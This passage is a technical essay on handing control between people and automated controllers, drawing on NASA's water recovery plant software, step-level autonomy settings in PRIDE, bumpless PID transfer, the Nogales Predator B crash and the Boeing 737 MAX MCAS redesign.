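### Preparing the plant for four jobs

The supervisory software supported four jobs in 2004, and each needed a different configuration:

| Job | Hardware before the work starts | Automation suspended | Who does the work |
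|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing the nitrifier tubes | Water flowing through the biological processor | Automatic shutdowns on tube pressure | An engineer, by hand |
| Extra slough of the reverse-osmosis membranes | Reverse osmosis shut down | The normal reverse-osmosis cycle | The controller, at an engineer's request |
| Replacing the membranes | Reverse osmosis shut down, with the subsystems upstream and downstream in standby | The normal reverse-osmosis cycle and normal processing in those subsystems | An engineer, by hand |
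| Calibrating the pressure sensors | The biological processor in standby and disconnected from the subsystems downstream | Normal processing in the biological processor | An engineer, by hand |

Martin and colleagues mention suspending a safety response only for clearing the nitrifier tubes. In the other three rows, the automation stops because the equipment shuts down or goes into standby. Preparing to clear the tubes is therefore the riskiest of the four preparations, because the equipment keeps running while part of its protection is off.

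Shutting down reverse osmosis to replace the membranes triggers automatic actions in the neighbouring subsystems, such as starting the evaporation subsystem's condensate pump. When reverse osmosis failed during the water test, the other subsystems eventually reached standby without any instruction, but pumps started and changed speed in the meantime. The evaporation subsystem emptied its tank, the final stage ran out of water, and the biological processor's feed pump slowed to a stop as its outlet vessel filled. The supervisory software puts the neighbouring subsystems in standby first so that the engineer doesn't have to open the membranes during that sequence.

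Calibration needs a standby for another reason. The controller runs the biological processor mainly from its pressure readings, and during calibration those readings are not reliable information about the water. If the controller kept acting on them, it would adjust the pumps in response to the engineer's tests.

### From request to ready

When Ann asks to do one of these jobs, the software goes through five steps:

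1. It predicts the job's effects. It breaks the preparation down into individual actions and works out which parts of the plant they affect.
2. It compares the current states of eight valves and ten pumps with the states the job needs, and lists the differences.
3. If Ann gets authorization and still wants to continue, it has the controller reconfigure the plant. This changes the controller's own behaviour as well as the hardware.
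4. When the preparation reaches a step that only a person can carry out, the controller asks Ann to do it and waits for her to confirm that she has.
5. After the last step, the authorization manager informs her that the plant is ready.

The comparison in the second step is easy to state in symbols. Let R be the set of valves and pumps whose state matters for the job. For each device d in R, let s(d) be its current state and r(d) the state the job requires. The list of differences is

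K = {d ∈ R : s(d) ≠ r(d)}

Suppose Ann wants to replace the membranes while reverse osmosis is in the middle of its cycle. With illustrative settings for five of the devices, the comparison might look like this:

| Device | Current state | Required state | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed pump | On | Off | Stop it |
| Recirculation pump | On | Off | Stop it |
| Process valve | Secondary stage | Off | Turn it |
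| Outlet valve | To the final stage | Off | Turn it |
| Evaporation condensate pump | Off | Off | None |

K contains four devices. If the job has no requirement for the other 13, the software leaves them as they are.

The sequencer's valve procedure suits this kind of preparation. It checks the valve's position before sending a command and finishes immediately if the valve is already in the right place. Otherwise it turns the valve, and the procedure fails if the sensors don't confirm the new position within a set time. A preparation that stops halfway can therefore start again from the beginning without moving anything twice.

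Preparing the hardware for a person to act can take much longer than getting permission. The valves turned quickly, but the final stage's oxygen concentrator took several minutes to turn off, and the evaporation heaters took at least ten minutes to cool.

The system could also be "ready" while water in the membranes was still under pressure, because the software's models did not cover required pressures. Even with the feed pump off, Ann would have to read a gauge before opening anything.

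The controller had never needed three of these four preparations when it ran the plant alone, so the team had to add them. Martin and colleagues concluded that engineers should be able to add more such procedures later, ideally without taking the plant offline, because no designer can foresee every manual job.

### When a confirmation is wrong

The controller usually has only Ann's confirmation that a manual step is done. If she turns a valve but forgets to confirm it, the preparation pauses until she does. If she confirms a step that she hasn't done, or has done on the wrong valve, all the later steps go ahead as if it had been done correctly.

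Suppose that preparing to clear the tubes includes opening a hand valve to let water through, and Ann opens the one next to it by mistake. When she confirms the step, the controller suspends the pressure shutdowns. Pressure then builds behind the closed valve, and the shutdown that would normally stop the pump is off. During a membrane replacement, a false confirmation could lead her to open a housing that is still connected to pressurized water.

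A designer can reduce this risk by checking the confirmation against other evidence. In their plans for a Mars base, Dorais and colleagues describe software that follows an astronaut's manual work and announces any skipped step, such as not turning the evaporator off before removing its wick. Schreckenghost and colleagues planned for Ariel to use a person's location and scheduled tasks as indirect evidence that they had finished a job. Location is weak evidence here, because it would show that Ann was beside the tubes but not which valve she had turned.

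An independent measurement is better. *Adjustably Autonomous Multi-agent Plan Execution with an Internal Spacecraft Free-Flying Robot Prototype* (Dorais and Nicewarner, 2003) describes a small robot designed to fly inside a space station. In one scenario, the life-support software asks an astronaut to repair a faulty temperature sensor. After the astronaut confirms the repair, the software has the robot measure the temperature at the same spot and treats the sensor as healthy only when the two readings agree.

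At the water plant, the pressure in the tubes could serve the same purpose. The team had chosen nitrifier pumps that gave no feedback on their speed, and a controls engineer estimated that the pressure would take three to five minutes to show whether a pump had responded. When the software records such a pump as "on", it means only that the controller has ordered it on. The software should therefore wait until the pressure confirms the flow before it suspends any shutdowns, even if Ann is impatient to begin.

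The software is sometimes wrong when it disagrees with a person. In Dorais and Nicewarner's example, a robot can't get through a hatch and infers that the hatch is closed, when somebody is actually standing in the way. A person can correct the robot's record. When a reading contradicts Ann's confirmation, the preparation should therefore stop until she has looked again, and neither the reading nor her confirmation should automatically take precedence.

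### How much to suspend

According to Schreckenghost and colleagues, suspensions in NASA's life-support tests ranged in scope from a single procedure to all automatic commands for a subsystem. For example, when an engineer took over oxygen control in the 1997 air test, the controller could keep transferring carbon dioxide.

Changing the evaporator's wick required a suspension of intermediate scope, so staff marked the evaporation subsystem as unavailable. The rest of the plant adapted by sending the reverse osmosis brine to an overflow tank and pumping it back when the evaporator returned to service.

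The largest suspension was in the spring of 2000, before the full test began. A failing power supply kept resetting the computers that ran the biological processor, which stopped its pumps. The water team took the biological processor and reverse osmosis away from the controller and ran them manually, with pumps and valves at fixed settings. They judged the hardware much less likely to fail than the controller. After the controls team replaced the power supply, the water team waited two weeks before handing the subsystems back. People watched the plant around the clock until the controller caught a failed nitrifier pump.

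That episode shows the cost of suspending everything, since people have to do whatever the controller was doing. If the supervisory system suspends too little, an automatic action can still reach the equipment in Ann's hands. A reasonable rule is to suspend an automatic procedure if it could change anything Ann is working on or relying on. Let E(p) be the components and readings that procedure p can affect, and N the ones that Ann needs the controller to leave alone. The supervisory system should suspend p if

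E(p) ∩ N ≠ ∅

The low-pressure shutdown meets this condition during a purge because it would stop pumps that Ann needs. The scheduled slough of the reverse-osmosis membranes does not meet it, so it can go ahead. The rule depends on the list of effects, so suspending the whole subsystem is safer where that list is incomplete.

### Why monitoring continues

The controller should keep monitoring the system, whichever tasks it stops doing. In the 1997 air test, Schreckenghost and her colleagues ran the monitoring software separately from the control software, so the alarms kept working under manual control. The engineer needs them because someone concentrating on one valve can easily miss a change elsewhere. The controller also needs an up-to-date record of what the engineer has changed to take over smoothly afterwards.

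Monitoring can be useful even when the software controls nothing. Dorais and colleagues describe a program that followed astronauts as they checked out the space shuttle's robotic arm on two flights in 1996 and 1997. It ran on the ground and used only the shuttle's telemetry to look for signs that the crew had started each procedure. It kept track of their progress even when data dropped out or the crew skipped a procedure.

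Alarms become less informative during manual work. If Ann is purging a tube, a low-pressure warning is expected, and a colleague in an office might telephone her about it or learn to ignore it. The "Purge By Staff" text on the main display gave a likely explanation, but it did not show whether the purge or a leak had caused the low pressure, so somebody still had to judge that.

### Replacing the protection

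The pressure shutdowns exist because pumps and tubes can fail, and they can fail just as easily while Ann is working on them. If the controller suspends a shutdown, something else has to limit the damage.

The most dependable substitute is a device that doesn't need software, such as a mechanical relief valve that opens at a set pressure. Bonasso and colleagues mention one in connection with the biological processor. No flag in the sequencer's memory can switch off such a valve, and it works even if the computers crash. However, it protects only against high pressure, so a plant would need another device to guard against a pump running dry, such as a level switch wired directly to the pump's power.

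It may also be possible to change a shutdown's limits instead of suspending it. Schreckenghost and colleagues found it useful to adjust the controller's settings and warning thresholds while it was running. Suppose the controller normally stops a pump when the pressure falls below a or rises above b. During manual clearing it could use wider limits, a′ and b′, chosen so that

a′ < a and b < b′ < the relief valve's setting

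Ann could then swing the pressure as the job requires, while an extreme reading would still stop the pump. A separate flag for each tube would narrow the suspension further, to one tube, and the other seven would keep their normal protection.

The 20-minute timer restored the shutdown if an engineer finished a purge and forgot to end the suspension, so the nitrifier would not stay unprotected all afternoon. But the timer could not detect whether she had finished. If a purge took 25 minutes, the shutdown would come back into force five minutes before the end and might stop the pumps. That is usually better than leaving the shutdown suspended for too long, because the bacteria can survive for several hours without circulating water, while a burst tube is harder to fix. A warning a few minutes before the deadline, with a button to extend it, would avoid most unwanted shutdowns.

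Unlike Ann's lock, the suspension of a shutdown should end on time unless she extends it, because it leaves the plant exposed. But a timer would be dangerous if the returning automation could start equipment that she has open, as it could during a membrane replacement. In that case, the suspension should last until she confirms that she has finished.

Finally, the main display should list each suspended shutdown, who requested the suspension, and when it will end, so that nobody nearby relies on protection that isn't there.

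### Setting autonomy for each step

The water plant's software could prepare only for the jobs it had models of. In 2008, Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, in *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures*, described a more flexible method, which starts from the written procedures that crews and flight controllers already follow. An operator can give each part of a procedure one of three settings:

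- **Manual:** a person carries it out using the spacecraft's ordinary displays, while the software prompts them and asks them to confirm when they have finished.
- **Consent:** the software carries it out after a person approves.
- **Automated:** the software carries it out as soon as its preconditions are met.

A procedure consists of steps, and a step consists of instructions, such as sending one command or checking one reading. An operator can choose a setting at any of these levels. A part without its own setting takes the setting of the level above. If no level above has a setting, the part's setting is undefined.

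Schreckenghost and colleagues give the example of procedure 3209, in which step 10 requires consent. Suppose an operator has also set the procedure as a whole to automated and one instruction in step 10 to manual:

| Part | Its own setting | Setting that applies |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure 3209 | Automated | Automated |
| Step 9 | None | Automated |
| Step 10 | Consent | Consent |
| First instruction in step 10 | None | Consent |
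| Second instruction in step 10 | Manual | Manual |

Inheritance saves work, but it can mislead an operator who wants to lower the autonomy quickly. If the operator changes the whole procedure to manual, step 9 becomes manual, but step 10 still requires only consent. A step explicitly set to automated would still run by itself. Before working on the equipment, the operator therefore needs to see the setting that applies to each step, not just the setting for the whole procedure.

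The procedure's author limits these choices in advance by marking each instruction as manual only, automated only, or open to both. Some limits are physical, since the equipment may have no suitable sensor, or the response may have to come within milliseconds, which is too fast for this kind of software. Other limits come from flight rules, a mission's standing rules, which may reserve a decision for people or always require their approval. Because the procedure already contains both a manual and an automated method, operators can switch between them without having the procedure certified again.

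If a person refuses consent, the software stops the procedure and exits, which could leave the equipment half prepared. A plant that used this method would need a safe stopping point before each request for consent, and a separate rule for requests that nobody answers.

For the nitrifier, a procedure might automatically check that water is flowing, ask for consent before suspending the shutdowns, and leave the clearing to Ann. Dorais and Nicewarner had earlier attached settings to individual decisions instead of steps. Their seven settings ranged from forbidding a command to leaving the decision to a person. Between these, the software could act without announcing it, announce its action, or announce both the plan and the action. The other two settings had it ask for approval and differed only in how it treated a lack of reply.

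### The power-switch test

Schreckenghost and colleagues tested their method on a detailed simulation of the International Space Station. They simulated a power switch tripping unexpectedly, which cuts power to everything the switch supplies. The procedure for this fault is to look for the cause and close the switch again if that is safe.

The team ran the procedure twice, first with all 16 steps set to manual and then with eight set to automated. They changed only these settings, and both runs ended with the fault diagnosed and the right action taken. This is good evidence that one procedure can support both manual and partly automated operation.

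The test gives much weaker evidence that the method saves time or prevents mistakes. The partly automated run seemed faster because nobody had to find the right display before checking a reading, but the team called its speed data anecdotal. The team also argued that automation reduces the chance of human error, but the test did not measure error rates or workload. The operators chose the settings before each run, so the test did not show what happens when someone lowers the autonomy of a procedure already under way.

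To automate a step in a procedure, the team had to state what must be true before the step starts and what shows that it has worked. The existing procedures often left out these conditions because flight controllers learned them in training. Recording them also helps engineers, who can check them when doing a step manually.

The team also applied the method to Centaur, a humanoid robot, with a delay of 5 to 10 seconds between operator and robot. One procedure paused until a person had verified that the robot's base was available, then sent the commands to move it. To save time, the team was investigating whether to send several commands in a row without confirming the effect of each. Skipping these confirmations is reasonable for a slow robot on open ground, but it removes the check that would catch a wrong confirmation before the next movement.

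### Step-by-step autonomy in current software

TRACLabs, the Houston company where several of these researchers worked, develops a successor called PRIDE. NASA has used PRIDE to write procedures for a prototype display for its Orion spacecraft. In 2013, TRACLabs began marketing PRIDE to other industries, starting with oil companies.

In July 2026, the company was offering a browser-based version called PRIDE View. It shows a procedure step by step alongside live telemetry, and the operator adjusts the autonomy with controls at the top of the screen. When a person or the software completes an instruction, PRIDE View checks it off and moves to the next one that applies. Authors can add automation by dragging commands and telemetry into an existing procedure, without programming.

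This is more flexible than the water plant's four fixed preparations, and it puts the evidence next to the instruction, so an operator about to confirm that a valve is closed can see whether the flow has stopped. That connection is still unusual in spaceflight. Gabbert, Devereaux and colleagues (2023) note in *Integrated Mission Operation Concepts for the Dream Chaser® Cargo System* that schedules, procedures and command systems typically exchange little or no information.

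Several operators can also work on the same procedure in PRIDE View at once, which helps them follow each other's progress. But sharing a checklist does not prepare the equipment or reserve it for one person. If Ann and Ben both had the tube-clearing procedure open, they would still need a lock on the biological processor, and the controller would still have to suspend the pressure shutdowns before either touched a valve.

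## Handing control to another person or back to the controller

When Ann finishes clearing the nitrifier tubes, she gives control back to the controller. If her shift ends first, she gives it to Ben. Either handover can go wrong even when everyone involved has permission to act. The new commander's settings may not match the state of the machine, the software may restart equipment that another person still needs off, or the controller may resume before the person has finished.

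### Matching the controller to the machine

Many controllers for valves, pumps and heaters calculate their output as

u = K·e + I

The output u might be how far to open a valve. The error e is the difference between the target value and the measured one, and K sets how strongly the controller reacts to it. I is a correction that the controller accumulates from past errors. This correction keeps changing while an error remains, so the output can settle only once the error reaches zero. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) cites a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, China, in which 94.4% of the controllers were of this type.

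The accumulated correction causes trouble after manual control. Suppose Ann has set a valve to 40% open. The controller's output no longer reaches the valve, but if the calculation keeps running, I goes on changing in response to an error that the controller can't correct. Say that K = 2, e = 3 and I has reached 60 by the time she hands the valve back. The controller's first output is then

u = 2 × 3 + 60 = 66

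The valve jumps from 40% to 66% open, although nothing in the plant has changed. To prevent this, the controller has to choose I so that its first output equals Ann's last setting:

I = u_manual − K·e = 40 − 2 × 3 = 34

Engineers call this bumpless transfer. The size of the bump is the difference between the stale and correct values of I, which is 26 percentage points here.

The controller can calculate I once, at the switch, or keep adjusting it throughout the manual period. In the continuous version that Åström and Murray describe, the controller compares its own output with the manual setting and uses the difference to correct I. Normal accumulation continues at the same time, so a small gap can remain. If kᵢ is the rate of normal accumulation and kₜ the strength of the correction, a constant error leaves a gap of

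(kᵢ / kₜ) × e

Åström and Murray use values of 0.2 and 2 for a car's cruise control. With those values, an error of 3 leaves a gap of 0.3, so Ann's valve would move to 40.3%, which is close enough for most purposes.

*PID Control with Bumpless Transfer*, a page of teaching code, recalculates the integral term, I, at every step so that the output follows a tracked value. This also solves windup, a related problem in which I keeps growing after the equipment reaches its physical limit. In both problems, the controller's calculated output no longer matches what the equipment is doing. In Åström and Murray's simulation of windup, a car meets a hill so steep that it loses speed even after the cruise control opens the throttle fully. The car gets back to its set speed after about 20 seconds, but by then I is so large that the car overshoots and needs another 15 seconds to settle.

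The formula works only if the controller has the manual setting. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* explains that the company's controllers start from either the output the operator set or a "tieback" signal that reports the manual output. They can also switch smoothly when they don't use accumulated errors, but an engineer can turn that feature off, so a plant should test it. If Ann had changed the speed of one of NASA's nitrifier pumps at the pump, she would have had to enter the new speed before handing the pump back to the controller, because those pumps did not report their speed.

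A smooth switch also doesn't determine which target the controller should use next. In a question published on ISA Interchange, an industrial automation blog, engineer Brian Hrankowsky writes that 99% of the time, people in his plants use "bumpless transfer" to mean that the target changes to match the current measurement. The error is then zero, and the valve stays where it is until something changes. Alternatively, the controller can keep its old target, start from Ann's setting, and gradually move the valve until the error is zero.

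Changing the target makes sense if Ann deliberately moved the plant to a new operating point. If she only let the acidity drift while she worked, changing the target would make the controller hold the wrong acidity indefinitely, so the screen should show her the target before she hands over control.

### The Predator crash near Nogales

A lever left in an old position can also supply a stale setting. On 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after its pilot switched control from one console to another. It came down within 100 yards of a house but injured nobody. Switching consoles stopped the engine, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the drone's operator, US Customs and Border Protection.

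The ground station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for a camera operator. Either could fly the drone, and the function of one lever depended on which console was in control:

| Lever position | On the console flying the drone | On the camera operator's console |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
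| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Closes the iris |

During the flight the pilot's console froze, so he switched control to the camera operator's console. He didn't consult the checklist, which required him to match the second console's levers to those on the first before switching. The camera operator's lever was in the middle, its usual position, so the fuel valve closed when the second console took control.

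The pilot noticed the drone was losing height but did not know why. The second console's main display was not showing engine data, which camera operators don't need, and the station used the same warning tone for every fault. He could not easily tell whether this console had frozen too, so he sent the drone onto the automatic route it flies when it loses its radio link. Running on battery power, the drone shut off its satellite link and the transponder that reported its position to air traffic control. It then glided below the ground station's line of sight, and it could not reopen the fuel valve automatically. The NTSB found that the second console had been working all along. If the pilot had quickly recognised the engine failure, he should have been able to restart the engine.

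The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor from the ground station. The pilot had flown the Predator A, which has no such lever, for 519 hours, but the Predator B for only 27. The NTSB also blamed repeated console failures, poor maintenance by the manufacturer and weak oversight by the operator. The consoles had frozen nine times in three months, including twice before take-off on the day of the crash. After the last freeze, staff swapped the main circuit boards between the two consoles, which could have moved the fault to the backup.

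The pilot made a serious mistake, but the design made it easy to make. In July 2004, the engine of a similar drone operated by the US Coast Guard had shut down after its crew switched positions, although that crew restarted it. The Nogales crash led to a proposal to block transfers of control while the levers were in different positions. As of October 2007, the NTSB had not received enough detail to judge the change.

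Software that blocks a transfer when a lever is set wrong is more reliable than a checklist, but a pilot whose console has frozen can't wait long. The software should therefore show which lever is wrong and where to put it. It should also compare the new console's levers with the settings the aircraft reports, rather than with the old console's levers, because a frozen console's levers may not match the last commands that reached the aircraft. Another option is bumpless transfer, in which the aircraft keeps its current fuel setting until the pilot has moved the new lever to match. This causes no delay, but the lever's position is misleading until then.

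### Changing people in the middle of a job

NASA's software had a different problem with handovers between people, because each authorization belonged to the person who had requested it. Martin and colleagues describe how a user gives up control but not how she passes it to a colleague. When she releases control, the authorization manager first notifies the reconfiguration program that the job no longer needs its special settings, then ends the authorization.

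Suppose Ann's shift ends while the membranes are out of the reverse-osmosis subsystem. If she releases control so that Ben can request it, the software could start undoing the preparations while the equipment is still open. Carla could also get the lock before Ben does. A shift change therefore needs a single operation that replaces Ann's name with Ben's and leaves the scope, hardware settings and suspensions unchanged. Ben should have to accept the transfer, preferably after Ann has shown him which parts are open.

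### Undoing one job while another continues

Suppose activity A needs valve 1 closed and pump 1 off. While A is in progress, activity B begins, and it also needs pump 1 off. When A ends, valve 1 may reopen, but the pump has to stay off until B ends.

When an activity ends, the software must keep every setting that a remaining activity needs. It should undo all the others, because no setting should stay in force without a reason.

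In symbols, let C(A) be the settings that activity A requires, and let B₁, B₂ and so on be the activities still in progress. When A ends, the software may undo

C(A) ∖ (C(B₁) ∪ C(B₂) ∪ …)

In the example, this gives

{valve 1 closed, pump 1 off} ∖ {pump 1 off} = {valve 1 closed}

The software can apply the rule by keeping a list of the activities that need each setting:

| Event | Who needs valve 1 closed | Who needs pump 1 off | What the software does |
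|---|---|---|---|
| A starts | A | A | Closes the valve and stops the pump |
| B starts | A | A and B | Nothing, since the pump is already off |
| A ends | Nobody | B | Returns the valve to the controller |
| B ends | Nobody | Nobody | Returns the pump to the controller |

The software should return the valve or pump to the controller, which can set it to whatever normal operation now requires, instead of saving the state of the plant before each activity and restoring it afterwards. Restoring saved states would fail twice in the example. The software would start the pump at the end of A, while somebody is still working on B, because the pump was running before A. At the end of B, it would leave the pump off, as it was before B, although nobody needs it off any more. Saved states also go out of date, since the reverse-osmosis subsystem may have been in one stage of its cycle when the work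 began and need to be in another when it ends.

The rule can fail if its lists are wrong or incomplete, so before reopening valve 1 the software should check, as for any new action, that this won't disturb anything B relies on. Restoring only part of the plant can also leave it in a combination of settings that nobody planned. For example, with valve 1 open and pump 1 off, a tank might drain backwards. The software needs to check the whole combination before it moves anything.

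Martin and colleagues had only preliminary algorithms for this and reported no tests of them. Their coarse locks kept most overlapping activities apart, so the software rarely had to use the rule, but finer locks or overrides would make overlaps more common. The team expected the calculation to become harder as they added pressures, temperatures and the controller's own settings to their models.

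### How MCAS acted again after the pilots

On the Boeing 737 MAX, a controller called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) resumed its commands after the pilots had countered them. MCAS moves the horizontal stabilizer to lower the nose when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, is high. The aircraft's engines are larger and sit further forward than its predecessor's, and without MCAS the control column would feel lighter at a high angle of attack than regulations allow. MCAS works only when the pilots are flying by hand with the flaps up.

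False readings from a single angle-of-attack sensor activated MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' account of the Lion Air crash, explains the original MCAS logic. A pilot could stop or reverse MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but using them also reset it. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again. The designers assumed that pilots would trim the aircraft all the way back to neutral each time.

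If they trimmed back only part of the way, the error grew. Let m be the distance MCAS moves the stabilizer each time and p the distance the pilots move it back. After n cycles, the stabilizer has moved nose-down by

n × (m − p)

MCAS could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5° at low speed. If the pilots trimmed back 1.5° each time, four cycles would leave it 4° out of position, close to its full nose-down travel of 4.2°. According to KNKT, two cycles without correction would have reached the limit. Even a brief trim input allowed MCAS to act again, so a pilot making small corrections could end up worse off than one who held the switch for longer.

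Pulling back on a 737's control column normally interrupts nose-down trim, but it didn't stop MCAS. Boeing had disabled that function while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to lower the nose while the pilot was pulling back. The pilots could shut MCAS off with a pair of cutout switches, but their manuals did not mention the system, and its intermittent movements did not resemble the continuous movement covered by their cutout procedure.

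KNKT found that Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activation during development. They judged it no worse than a single activation, because they assumed pilots would correct each movement. Boeing simulated an unwanted movement of 0.6°, the limit at high speed, but not one of 2.5°. It also did not consider repeated false activations in its formal hazard analysis.

### Two incomplete handovers on the Lion Air aircraft

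The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had the same problem. MCAS activated 12 times, and about 3 minutes and 40 seconds passed before they used the cutout switches. They then flew on safely to Jakarta. The captain reported that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed but did not mention the stall warning or the cutout switches. KNKT's investigators heard no discussion of the aircraft's earlier problems when the crew of Flight 610 prepared for take-off.

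On Flight 610, the captain kept the aircraft under control by repeatedly trimming the nose up. He then handed over to the first officer without telling him he would need to do the same. The trim indicator, on which lower numbers mean more nose-down, stood at 5.4 units. A few seconds later, MCAS acted for eight seconds and brought it down to 3.4, and the first officer's correction raised it only to 3.6. As the activations continued, the force he applied to the control column reached 103 pounds, but he could not hold altitude.

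KNKT could not determine why the captain said nothing about the trim. He may have been overloaded, may not have realised how much he was trimming, or may have expected the first officer to see the need to trim. Lion Air's procedures did not require pilots who passed on control to describe how the aircraft was handling. A short statement would have been worth requiring, because a reading can look steady while someone is working constantly to keep it that way. If Ann keeps a tube's pressure normal by adjusting a valve every minute, Ben will see a normal pressure on the display and may assume he can leave the valve alone.

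### The redesign of MCAS

The FAA (2020) describes the changes that Boeing made before the 737 MAX returned to service:

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | One sensor | Two sensors, with MCAS inhibited if they differ by more than 5.5° |
| After a pilot trims | It resets and can act again after five seconds | It pauses and can complete only what remains of the original command |
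| What allows a new activation | The pilot releasing the trim switch | The angle of attack falling well below the threshold, then rising above it again |
| Limit on movement | A limit on each command, but none on the total | One command for each period of high angle of attack, with a limit that preserves the pilots' control |
| When the angle falls | It returns the stabilizer to its original position | It reverses only what it has done since the pilots last trimmed |

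The faulty sensor on Flight 610 read about 21° too high, so the comparison between sensors would have kept MCAS from acting. The new reset condition protects against a wider range of errors. A pilot may release a trim switch for many reasons, but the original logic allowed MCAS to start again after every release. Under the new logic, MCAS can start again only after the high angle of attack has ended.

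The last row resembles the undo rule for the water plant, because MCAS does not reverse the pilots' own changes. Suppose MCAS moves the stabilizer 1.5° nose-down, the pilots trim 1° nose-up, and MCAS then adds another 0.5° nose-down. When the angle of attack falls, MCAS reverses only the last 0.5°, which returns the stabilizer to the position the pilots chose.

The redesigned MCAS can still lower the nose again after a pilot has trimmed, if the angle of attack is high and still increasing. The FAA accepted this because the aircraft needs MCAS to meet the handling rules, and because MCAS is limited enough that pilots can counter it with the column alone. Close to a stall, waiting for a pilot's permission would take too long, so it is reasonable to let the controller resume within a limit instead.

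### A checklist for raising autonomy again

The 737's autopilot is easier to disconnect than to engage. According to KNKT, a pilot can disconnect it by pressing a switch, using the electric trim or applying enough force to the controls. It engages only if the pilots are applying little or no force to the control wheel and not using the trim switches, the cutout switches are in their normal position, and the disengage bar is up. In a plant, any one of several actions should likewise lower the controller's autonomy, but raising it should require a full set of conditions to be met.

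For the water plant, the checklist could be:

1. **Who may do it?**
   - The engineer who asked for the suspension, or the colleague who formally took over her job, restores the automation.
   - If neither is available, a supervisor follows the procedure for removing an absent worker's padlock.
   - A timer may restore a protective shutdown, but it must not restore anything that could start equipment someone has open.

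2. **What must be true first?**
   - The engineer has closed up the equipment, and the available readings agree with her confirmation.
   - No remaining activity needs the suspension.
   - The controller's targets are correct, and its accumulated corrections match the current settings.
   - The readings are within the limits of any shutdown that is about to return. Otherwise it will stop the pumps at once.
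   - If a fault caused the takeover, someone has found the cause and tested the repair. Before the Nogales crash, staff could launch a drone after restarting a frozen console, with no further check.

3. **How is the change announced?**
   - The display lists the functions that are about to return and the targets they will pursue.
   - An alarm sounds near the equipment before anything starts, with a tone that staff can't confuse with other warnings.
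   - Everyone with an activity still in progress gets a notice, and a second message confirms when the change has taken effect.

4. **How are forgotten suspensions found?**
   - The software regularly compares the suspensions in force with the activities in progress, and flags any suspension that no activity requires.
   - It also flags activities that have run well past their expected end, since an engineer who forgot to release her authorization will still appear to need her suspensions.
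   - At each shift change, the outgoing and incoming engineers go through both lists together and inspect any bypass switches that the software can't monitor.
   - Someone checks the equipment before clearing a leftover suspension, because the record may be wrong about who is still working there.

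## When the human answers late or not at all

Many steps in a handover depend on a person's reply. The controller may ask Ann to open a hand valve, or ask Ben to take over Ann's job at the end of a shift. Designers must decide how long the controller waits and what it does if nobody answers. NASA's engineers faced this problem in January 2004, when they began relying on the supervisory software at Johnson Space Center for daily work.

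### A year of paging engineers

From January 2004 to January 2005, NASA tested the plant's final stage, the post-processing subsystem. The engineers on call spent most of their time on other duties. Each week one of them served as Prime and dealt with any fault the controller couldn't fix, while another served as Backup. The person who knew the system best was the permanent Coordinator.

According to *Situation Awareness of Onboard System Autonomy*, by Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and Hudson, the Prime checked the plant every three or four hours in earlier tests. With the new software, his Ariel program notified him of important events, on screen if he was logged in and by pager if he wasn't.

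*Distributed Operations among Human-Agent Teams for Testing Crew Water Recovery Systems*, by Schreckenghost, Martin and colleagues, describes the first fault, which came on the day the software went into service. At 5:30 in the morning on 28 January, the control system lost communication, which suspended the control software until someone could reset it. Ariel paged the Prime, but his pager's batteries were dead. The Backup had no pager because the team had only one, which went to whoever was Prime. Colleagues who reached the laboratory before him noticed the problem but did not telephone him because they assumed the page had reached him. He learned of the fault when he got to work at 9:00, three and a half hours after it began.

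Without the pager, those colleagues would probably have called. In response, the team got pagers for all the control engineers, started sending critical notices by email as well, and reminded staff to telephone even after a page.

More pagers did not solve the problem, because engineers who needed a pager for nothing else forgot to carry it, switch it on or change its batteries. Schreckenghost and colleagues found that some important notices reached the engineers as much as 10 hours late, which is longer than the old interval between checks. Engineers who rely on an alarm have less reason to look at the plant, so if the alarm fails, a fault can go unnoticed for longer than it would under regular checks. A 10-hour stoppage in the biological processor would have killed its bacteria, though the final stage contains none.

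The team planned to look into mobile phones instead. Sending the engineer a routine test page that required an answer, perhaps every evening, would also have revealed the dead batteries before the fault.

### Passing the task to the backup engineer

If the Prime failed to respond in time, the planner reassigned the task to the Backup and notified both. On 4 March 2004, the team tested this with a simulated fault, deliberately timed for when the Prime was in an important meeting at the space center and the Backup was in a meeting off site. Neither knew when the fault would come, but they resolved it in about an hour.

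Schreckenghost and colleagues call this a worst case, but the pages apparently arrived, since the team complained that the messages made little sense away from the rest of the software. The test therefore shows that the system could cope with two busy engineers, but it did not cover pager failure. The team had only anecdotal evidence that automatic reassignment was faster than arranging the repair by telephone.

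An announced test two days earlier had shown that travel also caused delays. The planner had allowed too little time for the repair because it left out the trip from off-site offices, which took up to half of the total time for some tasks. An engineer who answers at once from across town may reach the plant later than a colleague who answers after ten minutes from the next building. The team was considering assigning each fault to whoever was available at the time instead of following the weekly roles.

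Travel time also limits how long the software can wait for each person to answer. Suppose the biological processor can safely stand still for five hours, and a repair takes one hour plus an hour of travel. Someone must then accept the task within three hours of the fault. If the software tries three people in turn, it can give each of them at most an hour.

The Prime sometimes replied slowly even after noticing the page. The next two alarms for lost communication, in February and April, were false. The Coordinator could set off such an alarm by accident while working on the control system, so the Prime learned to check first whether the Coordinator was in the laboratory and, if so, to telephone.

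### Five minutes, then the software decides

A time limit helps only if the software does something sensible when the time runs out. Researchers at the University of Southern California had learned this in 2000 from Electric Elves, a system of software assistants for their own research group. Each user had an assistant called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer the user to give a talk and order lunch. NASA's team compared Ariel with Friday, although Friday dealt only with people and Ariel also dealt with a controller.

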